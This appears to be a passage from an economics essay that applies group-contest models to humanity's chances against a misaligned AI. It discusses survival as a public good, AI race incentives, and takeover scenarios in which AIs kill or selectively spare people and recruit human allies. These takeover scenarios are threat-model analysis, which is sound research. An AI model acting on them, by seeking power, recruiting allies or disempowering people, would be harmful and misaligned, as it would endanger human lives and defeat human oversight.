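The extra cost makes the large group the underdog for a private prize even when the rest of the cost is cubic. With costs of a + a², each of the 99 has only 10 at stake and supplies about 0.01 units of effort, where α is roughly 0.02. If the prize is public, each has 990 at stake and supplies about half a unit, where α is roughly 0.5. The extra cost then hurts the large group little, but the group can no longer make victory almost certain by recruiting, because its chance of winning stays below about 92% however many members it adds.

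Proposition 1 remains correct, but its claim that a large group can win more often however private the prize depends on the assumption that the first unit of effort costs nothing, which is true of few real contests. When that unit has a cost, whether the prize is public or private matters again.

In *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, Pecorino and Temimi (2008) used Esteban and Ray's costs in a standard model of a group that provides a good for itself, with no competing group. As in Esteban and Ray's model, larger groups provide more if α is above 1, however rival the good is. Pecorino and Temimi then added a small fixed cost of taking part, such as learning what a campaign is about or travelling to a meeting, which is the same however much a person contributes. With this cost, they found that large groups fail to provide the good at all if it is rival enough.

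The contest between 99 people and one suggests why. With quadratic costs and a private prize of 990, each of the 99 expects to gain only about 0.013 by contributing instead of leaving it to the others. A fixed cost slightly above that would make each one stop, given what the others are doing. Some might start again if enough others stopped, since their own effort would then matter more. But in a group of 2,000, each member's share of the prize is less than 0.5, so if taking part costs 0.5, nobody would do it even if one person's contribution made victory certain.

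A public part worth 10 to each member would prevent this collapse, because somebody would still have a reason to act if nobody else did. Pecorino and Temimi model rivalry as crowding, which keeps reducing each member's benefit as the group grows, but in Esteban and Ray's mixture the benefit never falls below the public part. Whether a very large group can still act despite fixed costs therefore depends partly on whether some of the prize is free of crowding.

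The economist David Levine uses a fixed cost to explain farm subsidies in the Public Affairs Council's *How Small Lobby Groups Defeat Larger Rivals*. If lobbying takes a day's work each year and the subsidies cost an ordinary taxpayer less than a day's wages, the taxpayer has no reason to lobby, but a farmer who gets a third of a year's income from them has a strong reason to. In *Size, fungibility, and the strength of lobbying organizations*, Levine and Modica (2016) include a similar fixed cost for each member in a model of groups whose members act together. The small group wins when the prize is money, and the large group wins when the prize is non-rival, such as civil rights. This result is close to the common wisdom that Esteban and Ray set out to correct, although Levine and Modica reach it by a different argument.

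### Contributions that are all or nothing

Large groups have a cost advantage in Esteban and Ray's model because members can divide the work into small pieces. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study a case in which members cannot divide the work this way. Each of n people either pays a fixed amount c or pays nothing. If at least k of them pay, everyone receives a benefit worth 1. If fewer than k pay, nobody benefits and those who paid get no refund. There is no rival group, and the benefit is purely public.

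A contribution makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 of the other members contribute. Nöldeke and Peña assume that members cannot agree on who should contribute, so each contributes with the same probability. In equilibrium, the chance that a contribution makes a difference must equal c, since otherwise everybody would prefer to contribute or everybody would prefer not to. Two probabilities of contributing may satisfy this condition, and nobody contributing is also always an equilibrium. Nöldeke and Peña focus on the equilibrium that is best for the group.

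Even in this equilibrium, success becomes less likely as the group grows. A larger group has more potential contributors, but each member is less willing to contribute, and the second effect is stronger. When the group needs six contributors and the cost of effort is 0.2 each, a group of 7 succeeds about 97% of the time and a group of 22 about 47% of the time. In a group of 23 or more, nobody contributes. If the cost is 0.1, a group of 7 succeeds about 99% of the time, and the chance never falls below about 79%, however large the group.

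This example is a problem for both the view that cost decides and the view that public prizes favour large groups. The benefit is purely public, yet the larger group is less likely to succeed and its members have lower payoffs. Adding members does not lower anyone's cost of contributing, because each contributor still bears the full c. The example fits tasks that a fixed number of people have to do properly, such as crewing a lifeboat, better than it fits petitions or general strikes.

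The result also depends on members being unable to organise. If the group can name the six people who must contribute, each knows that the project will fail without them, so the project succeeds at any group size. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that can organise but do not know their members' private costs. In its model, success requires some fraction of members to take part, and this fraction can fall as the group grows. As the group becomes very large, the chance of success approaches 1 or 0, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls. A group of a million is in a much stronger position if a task needs 1,000 members than if it needs half of them.

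### When time and money become more costly

Whether α is above 1 in practice is partly an empirical question, and research on working hours gives some idea of the answer for time. Economists estimate how much longer people work when their pay rises temporarily by 1%. The inverse of this percentage is the elasticity of the marginal cost of working time. In a meta-analysis of more than 700 estimates, Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues (2024) found an average response of 0.5% both in hours worked and in whether people work at all. After they corrected for publication bias and gave more weight to the most credible methods, the response in hours was 0.2%. These estimates imply an elasticity of marginal cost between 2 and 5. The US Congressional Budget Office uses a central estimate of 0.4%, which implies 2.5.

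These numbers, which seem to put time well above the threshold of 1, describe a person's total working time, not the time given to a contest. Someone who already works 40 hours a week and gives one more hour to a cause increases total hours by only 2.5%. If the elasticity for total hours is 5, the α for the contest is about 0.1 at the first hour and reaches 1 only when the person gives 10 hours a week. If the elasticity for total hours is 2, it takes 40 hours a week. Time therefore fits Esteban and Ray's strongest result when people spend much of their time on a contest, as full-time soldiers or strikers do, but fits it poorly when they give an occasional evening.

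Much the same is true of money people give from their own income. Suppose the value of another pound is inversely proportional to what someone has left to spend. A person who gives away 1% of their income then has an α of about 0.01, and would have to give away half of it to reach 1. Businesses that can borrow freely may stay close to 0, but they may also face a fixed cost. The economist Matilde Bombardini's model of trade lobbying assumes that firms must pay an initial cost before they can make political contributions. The strength of an industry's lobby then depends on how much of its output comes from firms that contribute, not on the industry's size as such.

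Esteban and Ray predict that people on low incomes, who mostly contribute time, will form large groups to fight over things like job training and welfare payments. They expect the rich, who can contribute money, to form small, narrow groups to fight over tariffs and tax cuts. The prediction sounds plausible, but Pareto explains the same pattern by the fact that a tariff gives each beneficiary far more to fight for than a training programme does. Testing the two explanations would require comparing groups that have similar amounts at stake per member but contribute in different ways.

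The cost of effort can also depend on the stakes. People who could lose a lot may give so much time and money that each further sacrifice is much harder than the last, and α is then high even if it was close to 0 for their first contributions. Members of a very large group are unlikely to reach that point for a prize they must divide, because each share is too small to justify the sacrifice. They might reach it for a public prize, which is worth as much to each of them as it would be in a small group.

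## The view that survival is a public prize and favours large coalitions

Survival seems to be the clearest example of a public prize. If people win a conflict with a misaligned AI, each survivor keeps his or her own life, however many others survive. In Esteban and Ray's terms, λ, the public share of the prize, is 1, so a win is worth as much to each person in a coalition of a billion as in a coalition of a thousand. The larger coalition then has the better chance of winning as long as the marginal cost of effort rises at all. If the winners had to divide the prize, the larger coalition would have the better chance only if α, the elasticity of that marginal cost, were above 1.

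Unlike a group fighting for oil, the coalition has no reason to keep newcomers out. Winning may even be worth more when more people survive, since few would want to live without their families or without anyone to grow food and run hospitals.

This argument combines two separate literatures. Esteban and Ray proved the result about λ and α, but they were writing about lobbies and ethnic groups. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued that everyone shares the benefit of preventing extinction, but mainly to explain why people do too little to prevent it. The argument extends Esteban and Ray's model in a way that neither literature does, by treating humanity as one group in a contest against an AI, with survival as the prize.

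### How much a larger coalition gains

An AI may work far more cheaply than people do, and its copies may act as one. In the formula for the odds between two groups, both of these change the odds that people start with. They don't change how much the coalition gains by growing, provided that marginal cost rises with the same elasticity on both sides. If the coalition becomes k times as large, its odds of winning a public prize are multiplied by

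k^(α/(1+α))

and its odds of winning a private prize by k^((α−1)/(1+α)). The table takes a coalition with a 10% chance of winning and makes it a thousand times larger.

| α | Effect of doubling on the odds (public prize) | Chance after thousandfold growth (public prize) | Chance after thousandfold growth (private prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | 17% | 0.04% |
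| 0.5 | × 1.26 | 53% | 1% |
| 1 | × 1.41 | 78% | 10% |
| 2 | × 1.59 | 92% | 53% |

Being larger never hurts a coalition when the prize is public, but it may not help much. With an α of 0.1, which is plausible for people who give an hour a week, the coalition goes from 10% to only 17%. The case for large coalitions is much stronger if people make efforts that are hard to increase, which depends on how much survival motivates each of them.

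### Preventing extinction as a global public good

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes. He argued that reducing such risks is a global public good, so institutions should ideally divide the cost fairly among everyone. Even if fair shares proved impossible, he wanted an arrangement that provided roughly the right amount of protection.

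Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added that the good extends across generations as well as countries. Even a world government acting for everyone alive would capture only a small part of the benefit, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay for their protection. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, applied the idea to individual nations and concluded that they will tend to invest too little. Toby Ord argued similarly in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, that each government would like another to solve the problem. He pointed out that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies do not destroy it.

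Bostrom and Ord were mainly concerned that a global public good is non-excludable, so people who do nothing to prevent extinction survive along with those who help prevent it. The case for large coalitions depends instead on the good being non-rival.

Because survival is non-excludable, a coalition cannot offer it as a reward for joining. In Esteban and Ray's model, a group consists of everyone who would benefit from its victory, so all of humanity already belongs to the group that wants to survive. The coalition can grow only by bringing in people who were unaware of the conflict or unable to contribute.

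The fullest treatment of AI safety as a public good is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues. It uses the standard definition of a global public good and gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples. It defines AI safety as measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. AI safety belongs with these examples because it also protects people who don't pay for it. A company that makes its systems safer bears the cost but gets only part of the benefit, and a country can rely on safety work done elsewhere.

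Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good from the means of providing it. Safe and controllable AI may benefit everyone, but the computing power, money and skilled people needed to achieve it are rival, and companies can keep safety techniques secret. This distinction helps the case for λ = 1, because a prize can be public even when the resources spent on winning it are scarce. For example, a soldier can defend only one place at a time, but the whole country benefits if the defence succeeds.

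The report also acknowledges several limits. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may take pressure off the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government may refuse to share it with a competitor. Companies may invest less if others expect them to give away the results, and poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will hold back their development. These problems concern who pays for and controls the work, and none makes survival itself a rival good. But the report is conceptual and does not test whether people or states that see safety as a public good contribute more.

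Some leading AI scientists have endorsed the idea. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. Their Venice statement of September 2024, which Blomquist and colleagues reproduce in part, concluded that the global nature of the risks made it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The statement is good evidence that experts from rival countries see a common interest, but weaker evidence that their governments do, since governments also have to weigh safety against military and economic advantage.

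### What survival is worth to one person

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, put a dollar value on each person's interest in survival. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. People will give up money for small reductions in risk at roughly that rate, even though a typical person could not pay $10 million to stay alive. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year of American GDP per person ($85,000, according to Jones).

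Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His model has a single representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The person should spend on reducing the risk until another dollar would bring the same benefit if it were consumed instead. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

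With these assumptions, Jones calculated that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these calculations. When he counted one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline rose from 15.8% to 29.5%.

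The spending figures in at least the March 2025 version of the paper are hard to reconcile with its assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model this reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This seems to be because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods, which overstates the value of life about tenfold. If both are measured in years, optimal spending is zero in the baseline and about 5% of GDP a year in the version with one future generation. It would also be zero in many more than a third of the simulations.

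The $100,000 figure, which does not depend on the model, is the one that matters for a group contest. It implies that a purely self-interested person has a great deal at stake, and that this stake doesn't shrink as the number of survivors grows. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their case does not require longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

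### What one person would give

The baseline that Jones calls selfish differs from what a free rider would pay. An actual person controls only their own spending, but Jones's representative person decides for everyone at once, so when they give up a dollar, everyone else does too.

Suppose that $1 billion of spending would reduce every American's risk of death by one in a million. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth $10 to each of 340 million people, or $3.4 billion in all. A $100 gift pays for a ten-millionth of the project, so it is worth $340 to the country and a millionth of a dollar to the giver. A free rider considers only the benefit to themselves when deciding whether to give.

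The contest model gives an equally small answer. Members add effort until (1 − p)w/A = v′(a). Multiplying both sides by the group's total effort, which is both pA and Na, gives

N × a × v′(a) = p(1 − p)w

The left side is the group's total effort, valued at the marginal cost of effort. The right side is at most a quarter of w, whatever the size of the group. If survival is worth $10 million to each person, 8 billion people who care only about themselves will together contribute effort worth at most $2.5 million, or about three hundredths of a cent each. People in serious danger would probably value survival more highly, but even if they valued it a thousand times more, each would contribute only about 30 cents. When efforts are this small, an α high enough for group size to help much is implausible, and almost any fixed cost of taking part would stop people from contributing.

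The case for large coalitions therefore needs people to care at least a little about one another. Mayoral and Ray suggest that members might give some weight to their fellows' gains. Suppose that each of 8 billion people values a stranger's survival at a millionth of his or her own. All the strangers' survival together then matters to each person 8,000 times as much as his or her own, and each person's stake rises from $10 million to about $80 billion. With an even chance of winning, the group's effort rises from $2.5 million to about $20 billion.

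When the prize is public, this weak concern for others motivates people more as the coalition grows, because each new member is another life to save. A prize that the winners divide has a fixed total, so newcomers add nothing to it. Once concern for strangers makes up most of what each person is fighting for, doubling the coalition roughly doubles its odds of surviving, whatever the value of α. This is probably the best reason to expect a large coalition to do well, although it assumes that people care twice as much about twice as many strangers, which many people do not.

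Governments can also close the gap between one person's stake and everyone's by taxing their citizens. That leaves about 200 countries that might free ride on one another, instead of 8 billion people. If removing one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 to each person, it is worth $34 trillion to the population of the United States. An American government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore gain by paying $1 trillion to remove a tenth of a percentage point, even if no other country helped.

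Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which some member gains enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. They suggest that great powers pursuing their own interests might do this for AI safety, but warn that powers acting separately could also intensify the race to build more advanced AI. If one large country is willing to provide the whole benefit, others may contribute little, as Olson thought they did in NATO. The coalition's size then matters less than whether it includes such a country.

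### Stopping the AI instead of copying it

Besides the argument that 99 blocs of people could each copy a misaligned AI's strategy, Christiano suggested that people could do better in practice by coordinating to shut the AI down. Copying makes sense when the prize is a divisible future, since people who expect 99% of it lose little. When the prize is survival, a 99% chance of winning still leaves everyone with a 1% chance of death, and by Jones's figures avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 a person. A majority fighting for survival therefore has much more reason to stop the minority than to compete with it on equal terms.

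The 99 blocs also have a better chance of shutting the AI down if they act together. Each is only as strong as the AI, but together they have 99 times its resources. If the stronger side is nearly certain to win an open conflict, joining forces could reduce the remaining risk to much less than 1%. People would have to know which systems are misaligned, act before those systems gain more resources, and agree on who bears the burden. Christiano assumed that people would coordinate and did not derive this from what each person or bloc would gain by taking part.

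Averting some threats also takes more than a majority. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety measures that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from those that depend on the weakest participant, where one country with careless developers could endanger all the others. Esteban and Ray's result applies only when efforts add up. Bostrom worried similarly that banning destructive nanotechnology in most countries might achieve little if a few went ahead, and he doubted that the rest could always pay them to stop. He thought a powerful state or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused to join. When safety depends on the weakest participant, a large coalition's main advantage is its power to make others comply.

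## The view that survival is only partly a public prize

The case for a large coalition assumes that survival is the whole prize, that the people who fight for it are the people who get it, that losing means death, and that everyone wants to win about equally. Each assumption is open to objection. Most of the writers who object were not discussing Esteban and Ray's model, but their arguments affect either w, the difference that winning makes to one person, or N, the number of people in the group.

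### Survival and spoils

The winners of a conflict over advanced AI may gain much more than survival, and these other prizes are mostly private. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists possible gains for the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), including new markets, influence over technical standards, leverage over other countries and military advantage. The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the US government likewise expected whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to "reap broad economic and security benefits". Someone would also control the AI systems that remained after the conflict.

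For humanity as a whole, the spoils are worth little compared with survival. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth up to $25.6 trillion a year, which is $3,200 for each of 8 billion people. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent income of that size is worth about $64,000 today. The table compares this with the $10 million value that US agencies put on a life, and makes the same comparison for smaller groups.

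| Group | Members | Spoils per member | Survival as a share of the prize (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, taking everything | 8 billion | $64,000 | 99% |
| The United States, taking everything | 340 million | $1.5 million | 87% |
| A company, taking 1% | 5,000 | $1 billion | 1% |

A prize that is almost entirely public for humanity is therefore almost entirely private for a company's staff and owners. They gain most by winning alone, because every ally they admit takes a share of the prize.

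Even the table overstates how much survival matters to the company, because it is based on the assumption that the company's victory decides whether its members live. In a race between two companies, both staffs may live or die together whichever company wins. If the two companies' systems are equally safe, they are competing only for spoils, even though everybody's survival depends on how the race goes.

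### Building systems known to be dangerous

Katja Grace argues in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) that people with this much to gain may build AI systems that they themselves believe could cause human extinction. The builder keeps the gain, while most of the harm from extinction falls on other people, so even a builder who cares about humanity can take more risk than is good for it.

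In one of Grace's examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from people, and regrets it, but hires the AI because one purchase adds so little to the problem. In another example, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity, but calling off the project would badly damage their career. At those odds, calling it off would seem worthwhile only if humanity's future mattered at least a hundred times as much as their career.

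By Jones's figures, a purely selfish builder would accept a 1% risk of death for any sum above about $100,000. At the same rate, the social cost of exposing all 8 billion people to that risk is $800 trillion. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish people should take bigger gambles than humanity should, even if they value their own survival.

Competition further weakens the builder's reasons for restraint. Grace points out that someone who expects others to deploy dangerous systems anyway has little to gain by holding back, even if they would have stopped the technology entirely if they could. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the problem to carbon emissions, where each emitter adds little to the harm and suffers even less of it. It also notes that people have often risked their own lives for power, glory or scientific discovery, so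 the builder's own share of the danger may not deter them much.

The people who run AI companies seem to fit Grace's description. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Both went on building more capable systems. This is weak evidence of their motives, because each has said that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

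### Whether shared ruin deters a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which two countries are close to deploying AGI. The country that deploys first pays a cost K. With probability q the system is safe, and there is a prize M, of which the second country gets a share S. Otherwise, the system causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. The expected payoffs are

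first: (1 − S)qM − (1 − q)D − K

second: SqM − (1 − q)D

Both contain the same loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D. Going first is better by (1 − 2S)qM − K, which does not depend on D. Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy.

Suppose the first country to deploy takes the whole prize, deployment costs 10, there is an even chance of safety, and a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. For a prize of 100, the first country expects to lose 460 and the second expects to lose 500. Each would rather go first, although both would have lost nothing if neither had deployed. Each prefers going first to going second for any prize above 20, but the first country expects a net gain from deploying only if the prize is above 1,020. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises its upper end to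 2,020 and leaves the lower end at 20.

If one country thinks its own system is safer, survival matters again, but as a reason to race. Suppose a country gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. Going first then reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 100, which exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so it would deploy even if there were no spoils. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". A public prize can therefore lead people to compete if they disagree about who can be trusted to secure it.

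Tan's result depends on comparing only going first with going second. That makes sense if the rival is about to deploy whatever happens, but not if both countries could hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing to make it safe. With equally capable states, a winner-take-all prize and little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a state does best to pause as long as its rival pauses, if catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad for it as a safe win would be good. If catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad, the state does best to pause even while its rival races.

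By the figures in the table, survival is worth six to seven times as much to an American as an equal share of the country's spoils. This lies between the two thresholds, so each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race whatever the other did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that neither side gains by breaking an agreement not to build when the risk of catastrophe is above W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning safely and D is the loss from catastrophe. This threshold is about 13% for the United States in the table and about 99% for the company.

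The reply therefore works much better for states that act for their citizens than for companies or leaders who expect to gain personally. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, although many people with their own interests shape what it does.

Sharing the prize would help, but the shares would have to be nearly equal. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 1,000, a country would rather go first once the prize reaches 20. Giving the second country a quarter of the prize raises that threshold only to 40. For the two countries together, deployment is worth the risk only once the prize reaches 2,020, and the second country would need 49.5% of the prize for the first to wait that long. With an equal split, neither country gains anything by going first.

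### People who benefit without helping

A winning company can exclude outsiders from its profits, but not easily from survival. In Esteban and Ray's model, the same N people benefit from the prize, contribute to winning it and divide any private part of it. In a conflict over survival, nearly everyone would benefit from victory but many would not contribute, so these groups differ in size. If an alliance recruits a million people who would have benefited anyway, it gains a million contributors without adding any beneficiaries.

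This changes how the kind of prize affects a coalition's growth. The table shows how doubling the number of contributors changes a coalition's odds of beating a given opponent, for different values of α.

| Prize | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for everyone | × 1 | × 1.26 | × 1.41 | × 1.59 |
| A sum divided among everyone, whether or not they help | × 1 | × 1.26 | × 1.41 | × 1.59 |
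| A sum divided among the contributors | × 0.5 | × 0.79 | × 1 | × 1.26 |

Survival, a public prize, gives the same results as the sum divided among everyone, a private one. In both cases recruits add effort without reducing anyone else's benefit, because they would have received their own share anyway. The claim that a public prize favours large coalitions is therefore misleading when everyone benefits regardless. The coalition gains from recruiting only if each extra unit of effort is harder for a person than the last, so that sharing the work among more people reduces the total burden.

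Concern for strangers also gives larger coalitions less of an advantage when everyone is in danger from the start. It makes a coalition's odds rise in proportion to its membership only if each new member adds a life to those at stake. If all 8 billion people are already in danger, a thousand people who care about strangers are fighting for all of those lives. A second thousand adds effort but gives the first no more reason to fight. With quadratic costs, doubling the coalition then multiplies its odds by 1.41 rather than 2.

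The best reply is that Esteban and Ray's theorem does not concern recruiting. They remark that many groups are defined by what their members want, which leaves little room to choose a group's size. The people who want to survive are already a very large group, and if marginal cost rises with effort, their numbers are an advantage to the extent that they contribute. But the coalition still has to get them to contribute. Rewarding only those who help, for example with a share of the profits from safe AI, would give people a reason to join, but it would also reintroduce a prize that they have to divide.

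Another difficulty arises when humanity is split into rival groups, because people outside the winning group may also benefit from its victory. Esteban and Ray assume that people care only about their own group's victory and are indifferent among all other outcomes. They note that without this assumption, people might free ride on the efforts of another group whose aims they partly share. Suppose the United States, China and a misaligned AI compete for control, with chances of 40%, 40% and 20%. An American values an American victory at 10, a Chinese victory at 9 (survival without the spoils) and an AI victory at 0. The contest's expected value to this person is already 7.6, so another unit of American effort is worth only 2.4/A, where A is the total effort of all three sides. It would be worth 6/A if a Chinese victory were as bad as an AI victory. The same holds for the Chinese, so both countries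 put in less effort than they would if each thought that only its own victory could save its people.

### Losing without dying

Survival adds to w only to the extent that people would die if they lost. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction after a takeover by misaligned AIs at about 25%, and the expected death toll at about half of the people now alive. Keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such AIs could eventually control, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for them to do it. But killing many people might help them seize or keep power. The paper presents these estimates as rough guesses. If they are right, defeat means a 50% chance of death instead of certain death, and the survival part of w falls from $10 million to about $5 million.

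The estimate is an average, and the danger may vary from person to person. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might spare people to keep human allies during a takeover. Anyone who expects to be spared has much less to gain from a human victory than someone who expects to die if the AI wins. Survival would then depend partly on which side a person had taken, and the members of the human coalition would no longer have the same stake in winning.

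Other writers think that misaligned AIs would have strong reasons to kill everyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing everyone would be easier than watching people closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. A reader who replied to Redwood Research's estimate gave only a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little about keeping people alive, and argued that an AI that cared about people in the right way would probably not have taken over in the first place. Writers also disagree about whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer argued in Scientific American in 2025 that even setting off all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. But someone deciding whether to fight would be almost as likely to die in a war that spares a few thousand people as in one that spares nobody.

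People could also lose without a war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept people in charge would fall behind their rivals. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive to their citizens, as some oil-rich states have. People could lose in this way even if no AI planned a takeover and each one did exactly what its owner asked.

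Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have a shrinking share of economic and political influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the relative case, people stand to lose influence but not their lives. The total amount of influence over the future is nearly fixed, so if humans won, they would have to divide it among themselves, as the players in Taylor's games do. A large coalition would then lose the advantage that a public prize gives it.

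But some of what people would lose in this way is not a fixed total. A right to vote that still has some effect is a public prize, like the civil rights in Mayoral and Ray's study. Wages can be public in the same sense as a tariff, if one person keeping a job does not reduce what others earn. Land and energy are private prizes. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that relative disempowerment could become absolute and end in extinction, since people who had lost their influence could not protect the resources they need to live. Survival would then still be at stake, but later, when people had less power to defend it.

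Another reason gradual disempowerment fits the contest model badly is that the model requires an opponent whose effort competes with the group's own. Here the pressure comes from companies, governments and consumers who each benefit from replacing people with AI, so a large coalition would mostly be trying to restrain its own members.

### People who want different outcomes

Even if everyone's life is equally at stake, people may differ in how much they would give up to protect it. Some care less about distant dangers. For someone who discounts the future by 5% a year, a catastrophe 30 years away matters less than a quarter as much as one today. Tan cites a 2025 finding by Growiec and Prettner that a higher risk of extinction can make people more impatient, so they invest less in protecting a future they doubt they will have. But in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for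 society gives up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a very small long-run risk of extinction, especially if the planner is patient.

Others doubt that AI poses much danger, or any danger yet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Surveys suggest that both the public and experts are divided. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. By October 2025, according to poll results collected for *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. The two polls used different questions, so they do not establish a trend. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers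 that Roussel and colleagues also cite, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control.

People can also take the danger of superintelligence seriously and still want to develop it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, so for them even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth accepting. Someone with 40 years left who expected a safe superintelligence to provide 400 would live longer on average by taking any risk below 90%. For someone with 5 years left, the limit is almost 99%. Old and ill people may therefore want to move faster than the young. Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper that its analysis covers only the interests of existing people, and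 that this is not the view he would endorse all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this kind of argument for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

A few people would not regard replacement by AI as a defeat. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity, and that people should prepare for this but not fear it. By Esteban and Ray's definition, anyone who prefers that outcome does not belong to the human group, and might help the other side.

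None of this makes survival less public, since one person's indifference doesn't reduce anyone else's benefit. Indifference does reduce the number of people who will fight for survival, but it may lower the chance of winning less than one would expect. With quadratic costs, a group's effort depends on the sum of its members' valuations. If half of a group with an even chance of winning stopped caring about the outcome, the other half would do more, and the group's chance would fall only to about 41%. If nine tenths stopped caring, it would fall to about 24%. With linear costs, Baik showed that only the members who care most contribute, so the group's chance would not fall at all as long as one of them still cared. People who want the AI to win are more damaging, because their effort adds to the opponent's.

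## Does the kind of prize change which groups fight? Evidence from ethnic conflicts

Mayoral and Ray used ethnic conflicts to test whether the kind of prize affects which groups fight. Across nearly 1,500 ethnic groups, a group's size alone barely predicts how often it takes up arms against the state. Mayoral and Ray suspected that two opposite tendencies were cancelling out, with small groups fighting over oil and land and large groups over political power.

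### When a group would rather fight than share

In Mayoral and Ray's model, a group that makes up a share m of the population faces the rest of the country. In peacetime the state divides the prize equally. If the group challenges this division, the winner takes everything. Both sides are united groups, and the group fights if its members expect more from fighting than they get in peace. With p and w as before (the chance of winning and the worth of a win to each member), a member expects

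w × (αp + p²) / (1 + α)

after costs.

Suppose the prize is oil and costs are quadratic. A group with 10% of the population has a 25% chance of winning. If it wins, each member gets ten times their peacetime share, so each can expect 2.5 times the peacetime share before costs and about 1.6 times after. A group with 40% of the population has a 45% chance of winning, but each member can expect only about 0.8 of the peacetime share after costs. Groups below a quarter of the population therefore prefer to fight, and larger ones prefer peace. The small groups will probably lose, but their chance of winning is high compared with their peacetime share of the oil.

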